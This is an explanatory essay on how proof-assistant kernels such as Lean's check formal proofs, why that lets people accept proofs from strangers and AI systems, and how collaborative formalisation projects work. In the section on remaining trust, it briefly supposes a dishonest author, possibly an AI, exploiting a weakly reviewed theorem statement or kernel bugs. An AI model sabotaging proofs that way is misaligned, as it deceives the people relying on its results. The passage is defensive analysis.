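# Machine proof checking as a basis for trusting contributions from untrusted people and AI

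## What is a proof assistant, and what does its kernel do?

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language and checking the proofs. Those in use today include Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. Mathematicians use them to check long or delicate arguments, and engineers use them to prove that software and hardware meet a specification, a formal statement of what a system is supposed to do. A small part of the program, the kernel, accepts or rejects each finished proof. If the kernel works correctly and the theorem is stated as intended, nobody needs to trust the proof's author, who may be a stranger or an AI system. Most of the AI-written proofs of 2026 are in Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013.

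Ordinary mathematical proofs don't look like something a computer could check. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, by Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, defines a proof in theory as a sequence of deductions from axioms by formal rules. In practice, it is a sequence of arguments that convinces an educated reader, who assumes that the author could fill in the missing steps on request. That assumption is usually right, but in 1970 Noel Baker published a theorem about complex functions with a flawed proof. Other mathematicians built on the theorem for about half a century before one of them noticed the flaw. Two others then showed that Baker's method could not repair it, and in 2024 the result was again considered an open question.

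A formal proof includes every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes it as a proof that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In principle a person could do this checking by hand, but there are so many steps that in practice a computer does it.

*Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), defines a number n as odd if there is some k with n = 2k + 1. A definition like this names something in terms of notions already in place. "3 is odd" is a statement, an expression that can be true or false. Its proof consists of a witness, k = 1, and a check that 3 = 2·1 + 1. Addition and multiplication have their own definitions, which rest on earlier ones, until the chain ends in the rules of the logic and a few axioms, which are statements the system accepts without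 proof. Lean has three standard axioms. Users can declare more, but a false axiom can make false statements provable, and the Lean textbook gives an example in which one allows a one-line proof of 1 = 0.

Few people prove everything from the axioms. Lean's users share a library called Mathlib, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions by Hales's count, and a new proof can cite any of them.

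### A proof that swaps a pair

Lean treats proofs and programs as the same kind of thing. Every expression has a type, a label that classifies it. For example, the number 3 has the type "natural number". A proposition is also a type, and its members are its proofs, so `t : P` means that t is a proof of P. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and a proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of each.

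Take the theorem "A and B implies B and A". Under this reading, its proof is a function that receives a pair and returns the pair swapped. In Lean, with ∧ for "and", it can look like this:

```
theorem and_swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A :=
  And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

The first line is the formal statement. `A` and `B` stand for any propositions, `h` names the assumed proof of A ∧ B, and B ∧ A, after the last colon, is the proposition to prove. The second line is the proof. `And.left` extracts the first half of a pair, `And.right` the second half, and `And.intro` makes a new pair.

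Most people do not write proofs in this way once the theorems get longer. They use tactics, which are programs that search for a proof or build one piece by piece:

```
theorem and_swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

At the start, Lean displays one goal, to prove B ∧ A from h. The tactic `constructor` replaces it with two goals, B and then A. The next line proves B with the right half of h, and the last line proves A with the left half. Freer and Subramanian give both versions and note that both produce the same proof.

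Other tactics can do far more than this. Lean's `grind`, as its developers describe it, coordinates several specialised solvers, including one for whole-number arithmetic and one for algebra. However complex the search, the result is an ordinary proof in the same language as the two-line version above.

Between the typed text and the kernel stands the elaborator, the part of Lean that turns what a user writes into a fully explicit form. Tactics run during this stage. The elaborator also supplies whatever the user left out. `And.intro` needs to know which two propositions it is joining, for instance, and the author of the swap never wrote them down. With those arguments in place (the `@` sign marks that nothing is hidden), the proof reads:

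```
fun (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) =>
  @And.intro B A (@And.right A B h) (@And.left A B h)
```

This is the proof term, the object that goes to the kernel. It contains no trace of `constructor` or `exact`.

The elaborator has little to do for the swap, but it does a lot elsewhere. Even `1 + 2` needs expanding, because the explicit form must record what kind of number 1 and 2 are and which addition the plus sign stands for. A function that calls itself needs more work. According to the Lean reference manual, the elaborator rewrites such functions using a few primitive forms of recursion that always terminate, so the kernel doesn't need a separate termination check. Moving work like this out of the kernel is much of the reason it is small.

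### What the kernel checks

The kernel receives a name, a statement and a proof term. It first checks that the name is new, that the statement is a proposition, and that every variable in the statement is declared. Then it works out what the proof term proves, starting with the innermost parts. When it enters the function, it records that h has type A ∧ B, as the function declares. It derives the rest by applying one rule at a time.

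| Part of the proof term | What the kernel verifies | Type it infers |
|---|---|---|
| `@And.right A B h` | `And.right A B` takes a proof of A ∧ B, and h is one | B |
| `@And.left A B h` | `And.left A B` takes a proof of A ∧ B, and h is one | A |
| `@And.intro B A (…) (…)` | the first slot takes a proof of B and the second a proof of A, and both match | B ∧ A |
| the whole function | its body has type B ∧ A whenever h has type A ∧ B | for all A and B, A ∧ B implies B ∧ A |

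Finally, the kernel must check that the term proves the theorem the user stated. ammkrn's *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for programmers who want to write their own checkers, explains that the kernel infers the term's type, which shows what the term actually proves, and compares it with the stated theorem. Here the two match, so the kernel accepts the theorem and later proofs may cite it. They need not be written identically, because the kernel can unfold definitions and carry out calculations, so it treats 2·1 + 1 and 3 as the same number.

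Suppose the author forgets to swap the two parts and writes `And.intro (And.left h) (And.right h)`. If the elaborator fills in the hidden arguments as B and A, the first slot of `And.intro` requires a proof of B, but the kernel infers that `And.left h` proves A. A and B are arbitrary propositions and no rule makes them equal, so the kernel stops with an error. If the elaborator fills in A and B instead, the term is a valid proof that A ∧ B implies A ∧ B, but the kernel rejects it because the stated theorem is that A ∧ B implies B ∧ A. In everyday use the elaborator would report the mistake first, since it does its own type checks, but the kernel's verdict does not depend on them.

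The kernel also rejects circular arguments. It checks theorems and definitions in order, and a proof can refer only to those already accepted, so a theorem cannot be used in its own proof. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that compares checkers for Lean proofs, includes a 459-byte test file containing a theorem that cites itself. In late November 2026, 35 of the site's 36 checkers rejected the file and the other declined to process it.

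The kernel also guards against faulty tactics. Lewis (2023), in *Data structures and processes of a proof assistant*, defines a tactic that only deletes the list of goals still to prove. The tactic system then treats the proof as finished, but there is no complete proof term for the kernel to accept. Aesop, a popular search tool for Lean, contains a data structure that the kernel would reject if it appeared in a proof. Its developers marked the structure as unsafe, which keeps it out of proofs while letting the search code run. Users can still rely on the proofs Aesop finds because the kernel checks each one.

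The goal is soundness, which Lewis states as follows: if nobody has added axioms, no accepted declaration proves False. A single accepted proof of False would make every statement provable, so the kernel's acceptance of a proof would no longer be evidence that the statement is true.

Kernels are short programs. Freer and Subramanian put Lean's kernel, written in C++, at about 8,000 lines, and de Moura puts Nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust, at under 5,000. The Mathlib library has 2.5 million. A kernel can still contain errors, but it is short enough for a few determined people to read in full, unlike the tactics, the elaborator and the library combined.

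### Two designs for a small trusted part

Proof terms take up memory, which was a serious obstacle for early proof assistants. In 1972 the computer scientist Robin Milner had a proof assistant at Stanford, named LCF after the logic it implemented. Its proofs easily filled the memory of a machine that dozens of researchers shared and that could address little more than one megabyte (Paulson, 2022, *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*). For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard the proofs, as a lecturer with a small blackboard erases early steps to make room for later ones.

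The system must then stop anyone from writing down a theorem without having proved it. Milner used an abstract data type, a programming language feature that lets only a fixed set of operations create values of a given type. In his design, "theorem" is such a type, the axioms are its starting values, and the rules of inference are the only operations that return new ones. Users can write any program on top of these operations, but the language's type checker rejects any attempt to produce a theorem by other means.

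In the proof assistant HOL4, a user can prove that A ∧ B implies B ∧ A as follows. The operation `ASSUME` returns the theorem that A ∧ B follows from A ∧ B. Applying `CONJUNCT2` to it gives the theorem that B follows from A ∧ B, and applying `CONJUNCT1` gives the same for A. `CONJ` combines these two into the theorem that B ∧ A follows from A ∧ B, and `DISCH` turns the assumption into the "if" part of an implication. If the user gives `CONJ` the two theorems in the wrong order, the final result is the true but useless theorem that A ∧ B implies A ∧ B. No sequence of calls returns a false theorem, provided the operations are correct. HOL4 keeps the finished theorem in memory but not the steps that produced it.

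The other design is named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who created the early proof language Automath. A system meets the de Bruijn criterion if it stores each proof in full, in terms of a small number of logical rules, so that a small separate program can check it again, however long the proof is. Paulson thinks the main attraction is that a sceptic can write the checker personally and then needs to trust only that program and the logic. An LCF system stores no such proof, so anyone who doubts one of its theorems has to rerun the original proof script through the same kernel.

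Isabelle, HOL4 and HOL Light follow Milner's approach. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, by Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, says that everything in Isabelle/HOL, the most widely used form of Isabelle, rests on his idea. Rocq and Lean follow de Bruijn's approach. Lean can write its definitions and proof terms to a file that outside programs can check without using any of Lean's code.

Stored proofs have a practical advantage for work from strangers, because the recipient can do the final check without running the contributor's tactics. But the files can be large, and the one for Mathlib in the arena's test suite is 5.9 gigabytes. Paulson, who has spent decades on the LCF side, thinks that defenders of stored proofs overstate the moral difference between the two designs, and complains that both ignore the script a person would read. He wants scripts to be legible too, partly because a reader who follows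 the steps may notice that a definition is wrong.

### Finding a proof and checking one

To prove that 3 is odd, someone has to find a whole number k such that 3 = 2k + 1. Finding k = 1 is easy, and so is checking it. If the statement is instead that a particular 600-digit number is the product of two smaller ones, finding the factors may take longer than anyone can wait, but checking them takes one multiplication.

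Finding a proof can be much harder than checking one. A short statement may have no short proof, and a searcher cannot tell from the statement how long the shortest proof is or what new definition it needs. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether a proof exists. Checking a proof requires no search, because the proof term already specifies which rule applies at each step and the kernel only has to confirm each application.

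Proof checking is mechanical but can be slow, because comparing two types can involve a long calculation. According to the Lean manual, someone can construct input on which the checker never finishes, though Lean's developers know of no case outside deliberate attempts. Such input wastes time but does not let a false theorem through, because the checker accepts a theorem only after the check finishes.

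Checking real mathematics takes little computing time. Over 700 people have contributed to Mathlib since 2017, and according to the arena's figures for late November 2026, a complete recheck of the library takes 34 minutes of processor time with Lean's official kernel and 63 seconds with the fastest checker. The site calculates these times from the number of instructions each program executes. They reasonably exclude the much heavier work of running the tactics, which is part of finding a proof.

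A proof may therefore be found by any person or program, using any method. Freer and Subramanian compare a proof term to a certificate in cryptography, which one party produces by any method and another checks by a fixed procedure. In *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a teaching text built around a toy proof assistant, Naskrecki accepts that the search may take a terrible route and the tactics may contain bugs. The final check compares the finished proof with the original goal. The part of the program that manages the session keeps its own copy of that goal, so a tactic cannot substitute an easier one. A poor search method produces fewer proofs, or none, but those that pass the check are as good as proofs found by any other method.

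A language model fits this role well. It proposes proof text, Lean accepts it or reports an error, and after an error the model only has to try again. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Hales gives its length as 13 million lines of Lean. Hales's own formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, had about 500,000 lines and took roughly 20 years of human work. A person reading one line per second without a break would need five months to read the Fermat proof.

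## Why can a proof be accepted without trusting its author?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, is that certain points of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines, and no human has read it through, as McBurnett points out in *After the heroes* (2026). A day later the communities behind Lean and Mathlib certified the proof and declared full confidence in it. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), congratulates Alpöge, but none of the reasons it gives for believing the proof concerns him or Claude.

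Those reasons fit a general argument with four premises:

1. The kernel accepts only valid derivations.
2. The formal statement says what people take it to say.
3. The axioms are acceptable.
4. Somebody really ran the check, and the proof passed.

If a proof has passed the check and the kernel works, the formal statement follows from the axioms. If the axioms are true, the formal statement is true as well. And if that statement says what people take it to say, the theorem they have in mind is true. None of these conditions is about the author's skill or honesty, so the conclusion follows in the same way whether the file came from a careless student, a fraud or a language model.

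For the Riemann hypothesis, each premise had its own evidence. Mathlib already contained the formal statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a public log of the checks, reports that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. It also records that all 175,187 modules of the library compiled without errors and that Nanoda, the separate checker written in Rust, accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Dozens of other people compiled the library and got the same raw proof file, and several more checkers accepted it.

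Somebody has to run the check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes how Anthropic asked the blogger to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's machine ran out of memory, and the blogger declined to vouch for anything until the code compiled. Anthropic then gave the blogger temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there.

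Anyone can download the Lean code for the Riemann proof and run it, and the result is good evidence for the theorem whether or not anyone understands the proof. Some people doubted that anyone could check the proof. Angela Collier, an astrophysicist and science communicator, joked that her own "AI" had solved the problem in 250,000 pages that neither she nor her readers could check. According to Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, the page count comes from a written draft that Alpöge considered slop and chose not to post. Replying to Collier in *When science communicators spread misinformation*, sunshowers (2026) points out that nobody's belief in the theorem depends on that draft.

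### How refereeing depends on the author

Who wrote a proof matters much more in ordinary refereeing than in machine checking. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics. No researcher can verify every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians tend to rely on papers by people they know or from journals they trust.

Readers' attention is also scarce. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, cite an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, and add that only a tiny fraction ever convince a sizable group of readers. A long proof by an unknown author may never be read. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, recalls two complete outsiders who proved theorems close to his own field. Both proofs were unreadable. Mathematicians eventually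 refereed them, but Rute thinks the proofs were easier to take seriously because the theorems were fairly obscure.

Using reputation this way is reasonable. In *Discussion* (2025), a forum debate among Buzzard, Rute and colleagues, the mathematician Emily Riehl argues that human proofs are more reliable than their text suggests. When a paper leaves out a step, someone can often supply it, and when the proof contains a mistake, the theorem is often true anyway. An experienced author's name is therefore evidence for the result. A language model can write equally fluent text without providing such evidence.

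Publishing also relies on authors to check their own work and answer for it, as Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) observe in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. They set groups of AI agents to work on several scientific fields, and within weeks they had notes, drafts and proofs that would take them months to review. Nobody had done the initial check that referees normally count on.

Close reading by experts can fail to settle whether a proof is correct. De Millo and colleagues tell of an American and a Japanese team of topologists who announced contradictory results, exchanged proofs, and could not find an error in each other's work. Then a third team's proof supported the American result, and the Japanese team withdrew to reconsider. If both teams had written formal proofs from the same definitions and consistent axioms, a sound kernel would have rejected at least one of the proofs and reported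 where the check failed.

De Bruijn remarked in 1991 that journal referees who receive a checked proof "need not bother about correctness" (quoted in Bernstein 2025, *Papers with computer-checked proofs*). They can spend their time judging whether the paper is interesting and new.

### How much trust remains

Machine checking still requires trust, but in things other than the author. The union bound, a basic rule of probability, gives an upper limit on the remaining risk. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are related.

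Suppose that a formal statement has a 5% chance of being wrong, that there is a 0.1% chance that a kernel error let the proof through, and that there is a 0.1% chance of a fault in the checking procedure, for instance because someone checked the wrong file. Suppose also that the proof uses only axioms everyone accepts. Then:

chance that the proof does not establish the intended theorem ≤ 5% + 0.1% + 0.1% = 5.2%

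These numbers are invented, but they show how one risk can make up most of the total. Making the kernel ten times less likely to be wrong lowers the total only to 5.11%, while halving the chance of a wrong statement lowers it to 2.7%. With risks like these, most of the remaining effort should go into reading the statement.

The sum has no term for mistakes in the proof, because the kernel catches those, but the author can still affect the other terms. The 5% describes honest error, and a dishonest author would target the weakest term, which here is the statement. If such an author writes the statement and the recipient doesn't read it carefully, the risk could be close to 100%. The recipient can prevent this by supplying the statement and running the check personally. The argument therefore doesn't assume that the author is honest, but doubts about the author's honesty are a good reason to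 examine its premises more carefully.

How much harder this is depends on the adversary. In Rute's thread, the mathematician Timothy Chow contrasts a government promoting a strange cryptographic design, an AI model that is not malicious but is good at finding subtle bugs, and a person who refuses to admit a mistake. He advises people to say which of these a check has to withstand. AI models may sabotage proofs less often than the discussion suggests. Breitner (2026), who wrote one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, reports in *Riemann con leche* that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

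The remaining work is also easier to share across proofs. Refereeing one long proof helps little with the next. But every Lean proof goes through the same kernel, and most use the same axioms, so checking these helps with every proof that relies on them. Each new statement still has to be checked, but it is usually far shorter than its proof. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes a person checking the short, readable part of an argument while a formal system checks the long, mechanical part.

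### Credit without trust

Readers use the name on a mathematics paper to assign credit and as a reason to believe the proof. Once a kernel has checked the proof, they no longer need the name to believe it. The name can still record who had the idea, who chose the problem, who explained the result and who will answer for errors.

A kernel can check whether a proof is valid but not who deserves credit for it, because a proof term doesn't record where an idea came from. This limit matters in a dispute over fluid equations from September 2026. OpenAI announced that about ten thousand AI agents had proved, in 88 hours, that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time under a smooth external force. The day before, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted proofs of similar results for two related systems of equations. Both sides had checked their work in Lean. As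 Gusev and Bernal Neira report, Buckmaster says that OpenAI's run began after word of the pair's progress reached the company. OpenAI says that its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts to Codex, its coding agent.

The kernel checks only the formal proof, so someone also has to answer for the text around it. That text may describe the theorem wrongly, leave out earlier work or claim more than the formal statement does. When OpenAI released its collection of 722 papers in October, it listed only the company as author, which Benjamin Friedman (2026), in *Human skepticism and formal verification*, calls highly unusual in mathematics. Lean checks a proof in the same way regardless of who is listed as its author, but a reader with a question about one of these papers has no named person to ask.

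Some people still treat a successful check as enough for credit. The website Left to Solve lists 45,232 open problems and invites visitors to point an AI agent at one. According to Number 10's *SP-03* (2026), the site is promoted with the promise that a machine-checked result establishes the contributor's place in mathematical history. Many of the submissions that passed the check addressed the wrong question, but news coverage on 1 December still repeated the figure of 2,616 solved problems.

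Even a correct proof of the right statement may deserve little credit. A kernel has no access to the literature, so it accepts an already published theorem as readily as a new one. It also doesn't measure importance. In a Simons Foundation interview, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich notes that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but not interesting. Journals still need people to judge whether a result is new and important.

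Mathematicians have traditionally given most credit to whoever proves a theorem first, which can discourage anyone from explaining it. Bessis (2026) writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that he announced what he considers his best theorem as a remark on the last slide of a conference talk and never wrote it up. He now thinks that claiming the theorem destroyed everyone else's incentive to write it up. This problem could get worse if machines make first proofs plentiful. McBurnett quotes a 2026 lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao urged his colleagues to put less emphasis on being first and more on exposition, refereeing and finding the right proof of a result.

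### Is proof a social process?

The 1979 paper by De Millo and colleagues against formal verification of programs remains the best-known case against relying on machine-checked proofs. They call a proof a message. In their account, a mathematician who finds a proof tells a colleague and, if the colleague finds it believable, writes it up. Drafts circulate, referees read them, and a journal publishes the result. Readers then restate the proof, generalise it, use the theorem elsewhere and connect it with other fields. A theorem that survives all this comes to count as established.

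"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" argues that formal verifications cannot gain credibility gradually, as mathematical theorems do, because nobody can really read them, so a person believes them "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all".

But the paper's own account of belief suggests a reply. It says that when mathematicians consider a theorem true, they mean that formal logic could prove it, although for almost all theorems nobody has carried out the deduction. On this account, the social process gives indirect evidence that a formal proof exists, while a kernel checks an actual one. The indirect evidence can also mislead. The paper also mentions Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture, which stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw.

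People can examine a proof checker instead of accepting or rejecting it on faith. They can read its kernel, test it on false proofs, and write a second checker to compare results. They can also argue about definitions in a shared library and notice when one behaves oddly in use. This is also a social process, applied to the parts that every proof shares. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied to the paper in a *Letter to the Editor*, saying that it made excellent observations but that he thought it drew the wrong conclusions about verification. In his view, it compared sensible engineering with a version of verification that only the most naive enthusiasts defended. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) agree that people develop proofs socially and see no conflict between that and formal verification.

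In November 2026, after OpenAI's release, DeMillo and Lipton renewed the attack in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), asking who checks the checker. They say that to accept one of OpenAI's Lean proofs, a reader must trust the model's reasoning, the translation of that reasoning into Lean, the Lean software and the people who wrote the kernel. But the reader doesn't need to trust the model's reasoning or the translation of the proof, because the kernel rejects whatever doesn't follow. Only the translation of the statement needs a human reader. The reader must still trust the kernel and the software that runs it, and DeMillo and Lipton are right that inspecting source code cannot remove every doubt about the tools that compile it. That is a reason to use several checkers, whoever wrote the proof.

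Their complaint about usefulness is harder to answer. They write that a verified proof nobody can read conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, think this concern is what survives of the 1979 paper. They read its central claim as saying that readers make mathematics trustworthy, so an unreadable object has no trustworthiness at all. This looks too strong as a claim about truth, since the evidence for the Riemann hypothesis was already excellent before anyone could explain the proof. It is much more plausible as a claim about what other mathematicians can learn from a proof. *Epistemic Value of Proof* similarly argues that formal correctness is neither the goal of informal proofs nor the source of their value.

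### Is it an appeal to authority?

Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher at the Université du Québec à Montréal, accepts mathematical claims that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He says he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

Friedman takes his standard from Descartes, who recommended accepting nothing without being entirely convinced of it. He thinks mathematicians can be this strict because their objects are abstract, so deceptive senses are less of a worry. He borrows an example from Bessis, the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Someone who tries to refute it by picturing a third point will fail and come away convinced. Friedman also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists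 until compelled to agree. Lean automates the sceptic's part. Someone who only reads that Lean accepted a proof has not taken part in the dialogue or sharpened their intuition through it.

Friedman is right that such a person relies on something other than their own grasp of the argument. But mathematicians already do this whenever they cite a theorem without working through its proof. According to the Simons Foundation, they can't avoid it, so it is more useful to ask what kind of authority they rely on. A reader can rerun a Lean check, replace the checker with a different one, and submit false proofs to see whether it rejects them. Few readers can test a referee's private judgement in these ways. The checker also treats a stranger's proof the same as a famous professor's.

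The disagreement also depends on what someone wants to do with the theorem. Using it may only require knowing that it is true, while understanding why it is true requires studying a proof. Hullman (2026), in *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, recounts a thought experiment of Tao's about an AI-designed cancer treatment that has a formal certificate of correctness and a successful phase 3 trial, although no human understands how the AI found it. Tao asked how comfortable people would be taking it. His critics answered that a patient with stage 4 cancer would of course welcome it. Taking the treatment seems reasonable for the patient, but knowing only that it works wouldn't help a researcher design the next one.

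### Proofs that nobody understands

McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the Riemann proof, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". sunshowers passes on a distinction between a proof, which humans can understand directly, and a certificate, which a machine can check. In these terms, the Riemann hypothesis has a certificate, and mathematicians are still working towards a proof.

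Mathematicians can sometimes make a new proof understandable quickly. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Kallel and El Louadi describe how five mathematicians published a short, digested version of the proof the same day and traced its main ideas to earlier work, so readers could evaluate the argument and build on it. The Riemann proof is much longer, and a successful check doesn't show where its new ideas are.

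In 2025, Buzzard and colleagues debated what to do with such proofs on the Lean community's forum. Riehl had proposed that mathematicians should not accept AI-generated text as a proof until someone has formally verified it, a deliberately higher standard than for human work. Chow at first thought that the origin of a properly vetted argument shouldn't matter. He later warmed to the double standard, partly because mathematicians who dislike AI-written papers might come to value proof assistants as a defence. But he also warned that if admitting to AI help means months of formalisation, people will lie about it. Any rule based on origin has this weakness, because it requires trust in the author's account of how the proof was produced, and formal checking was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

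Tao was concerned that a machine-generated proof can pass every test and still lack the insight people gain while searching for a proof. They compare strategies, consult earlier work and learn from failed attempts, and some of that insight ends up in how they write the paper. Eric Vergo, who had left an engineering career at Apple to pursue mathematics, replied that AI systems leave complete logs of their failed attempts, which people could study. Tao agreed that such logs could be valuable. In his work with the AI system AlphaEvolve, he had found them in some ways more interesting than the final results.

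Vergo then supplied a test case. Over about 100 hours, he had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write more than 3,000 lines of Lean about Chebyshev polynomials and roots of unity, which are complex numbers that equal 1 when raised to some positive whole-number power. All the code compiled, but he refused to claim that it was a valid proof and said that the project was riddled with errors. He called himself barely a mathematician and said that the code used objects he had never encountered.

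This puzzled the mathematicians. Chow replied that if the code consistently compiles, the only possible errors are that the statement isn't what it seems to be or that Lean has a major bug. Vergo explained that the errors he had found, such as broken links and improper citations, were in the accompanying files. He had no reason to suspect Lean, but he was unsure about the formal statement because some of the mathematics was new to him. The proof's validity didn't depend on his understanding it, but someone who understood the statement still had to read it before anyone could rely on the result.

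Vergo asked whether the Lean community could handle 10 such submissions a day, or 1,000. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, suggested that AI-generated projects should not count unless they state their main result in a separate file that uses only Mathlib's definitions. A second file would contain only the theorem that proves that result, and could use any amount of other code. Reviewers would then have much less to read. Vergo hoped people could check the format automatically before submitting.

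## How have large projects used checking to take work from strangers and AI?

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers posed a research problem on his blog and invited anyone to contribute ideas. He called this the Polymath Project. Within a few months dozens of people had written thousands of comments and sharpened a known theorem about patterns in coloured grids. They published the result under the shared name D. H. J. Polymath. Fifteen more projects followed over the next decade, some led by Terence Tao.

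Tao enjoyed these projects but came to think the format could not grow. Hartnett writes in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that each additional participant made a mistake more likely, and the only protection was a moderator who checked everything carefully. A project could therefore accept work only as fast as its moderators could check it.

Dividing the problem into parts doesn't remove this limit. If a hundred people each prove one part, the moderator still has to read a hundred proofs, and one wrong proof can invalidate every part that relies on it. Later projects used a kernel to check the proofs. They still had to work out how to divide a proof among strangers and what people should review after the kernel accepted the pieces.

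### How a blueprint divides the work

A blueprint is a human-readable plan of a formal proof. It states every definition and lemma (a smaller theorem on the way to the main one) in ordinary mathematical language, sketches each proof, and links each item to its counterpart in Lean. Lean projects usually use a tool written by Patrick Massot and others for this. The tool also draws a coloured graph that shows which items depend on which and how far work on each has got, as Bolan, Breitner and colleagues describe in *The Equational Theories Project* (2025).

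People can take the items in any order because Lean accepts a placeholder, the word `sorry`, where a proof is missing:

```
theorem odd_times_odd (a b : ℕ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) :
    Odd (a * b) := by
  sorry

theorem odd_square (n : ℕ) (hn : Odd n) : Odd (n * n) :=
  odd_times_odd n n hn hn
```

The first theorem states that the product of two odd numbers is odd, and nobody has proved it yet. The second uses it to show that the square of an odd number is odd. Lean compiles both with a warning, so one person can finish the second theorem while someone else proves the first, perhaps without knowing what it is for. When that person adds the proof, the kernel checks it against the statement already in the file, and the second theorem needs no change. Until then, Lean can report that both theorems depend on a missing proof.

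This works only if the statements are right. If a lemma is false, nobody can prove it, and if it is true but too weak, the step that uses it fails. Either way, whoever maintains the blueprint has to revise it. A mistake in the statement of the final theorem is harder to notice, because no later step relies on it.

In a November post, Tao (2023) called the effect "decoupling". Contributors can prove a lemma without fully understanding the whole proof. Mathematicians who understand the proof can edit the blueprint without knowing how Lean works, and Lean experts can improve the definitions without knowing the field. Two people with very different backgrounds can settle a disagreement by narrowing it to one formal step.

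An early test began in December 2020, when Peter Scholze, a highly respected mathematician, asked the Lean community to check a theorem about "liquid vector spaces" that he and Dustin Clausen had proved as part of a new foundation for analysis. In his post, Scholze wrote that he still had some doubts about the proof and that he had sometimes persuaded people with wrong arguments. Johan Commelin led the volunteers, who worked from a blueprint and called their project the Liquid Tensor Experiment. They checked the part that worried Scholze most in about half a year and finished the rest in July 2022, so mathematicians did not have to rely on his reputation to accept the theorem.

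The next well-known case moved faster. In November 2023 Tao, Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners posted a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, and four days later Tao asked for volunteers to formalise it. The conjecture describes how much structure a set of numbers must have if its pairwise sums often coincide. For example, ten random numbers have dozens of different pairwise sums, but the numbers 1 to 10 have only 17.

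Within a day Yaël Dillies, then a doctoral student, had set up a blueprint with 13 sections. Tao split the proof into lemmas of about five lines each, where a paper might have used twenty lines. On 22 November he listed 22 outstanding lemmas, and people claimed them by replying to his message. By the end of the month he had more volunteers than tasks, and Kim Morrison finished one extra task 46 minutes after Tao posted it. The project took about three weeks.

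Hartnett reports that Tao wrote little of the code himself. Tao found this encouraging because it suggested that a mathematician without much skill in Lean could lead such a project if they could at least state the lemmas. Commelin doubted that this applied generally, because Tao's fame had attracted much of the help. He also pointed out that hiring committees had no settled way yet to credit people who formalise other people's proofs. Tao offered to mention contributions in letters of reference.

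The project still had a small bottleneck because Tao recorded by hand who had claimed which lemma, a task Bolan and colleagues describe as time-consuming.

### The Equational Theories Project

In both cases the proof already existed on paper. Rute (2024) asked on the Lean forum, in *Using ITPs for large scale collaborations*, how far anyone had tested the idea on new mathematics, with contributors who need not understand or trust each other's work. Daniel Weber, a contributor to the Equational Theories Project, replied that he thought it was the only large attempt so far.

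Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024. It studies magmas, which are sets with an operation that combines any two elements into one, as addition does with numbers. A law is an equation that holds for all elements of a magma, such as the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x. There are 4,694 essentially different laws that use the operation at most four times. The project aimed to determine, for every ordered pair of different laws, whether the first implies the second, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

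Some implications are easy to prove. If x = x ◇ y holds for all x and y, then x = x ◇ x must hold too, because y can be x. One magma that satisfies the first law but not the second is enough to show that one law does not imply another. For example, the commutative law doesn't imply the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. If x ◇ y is the average of x and y, the commutative law holds because the order of the two numbers makes no difference, but the associative law fails because 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 4) is 1 and (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 4 is 2.

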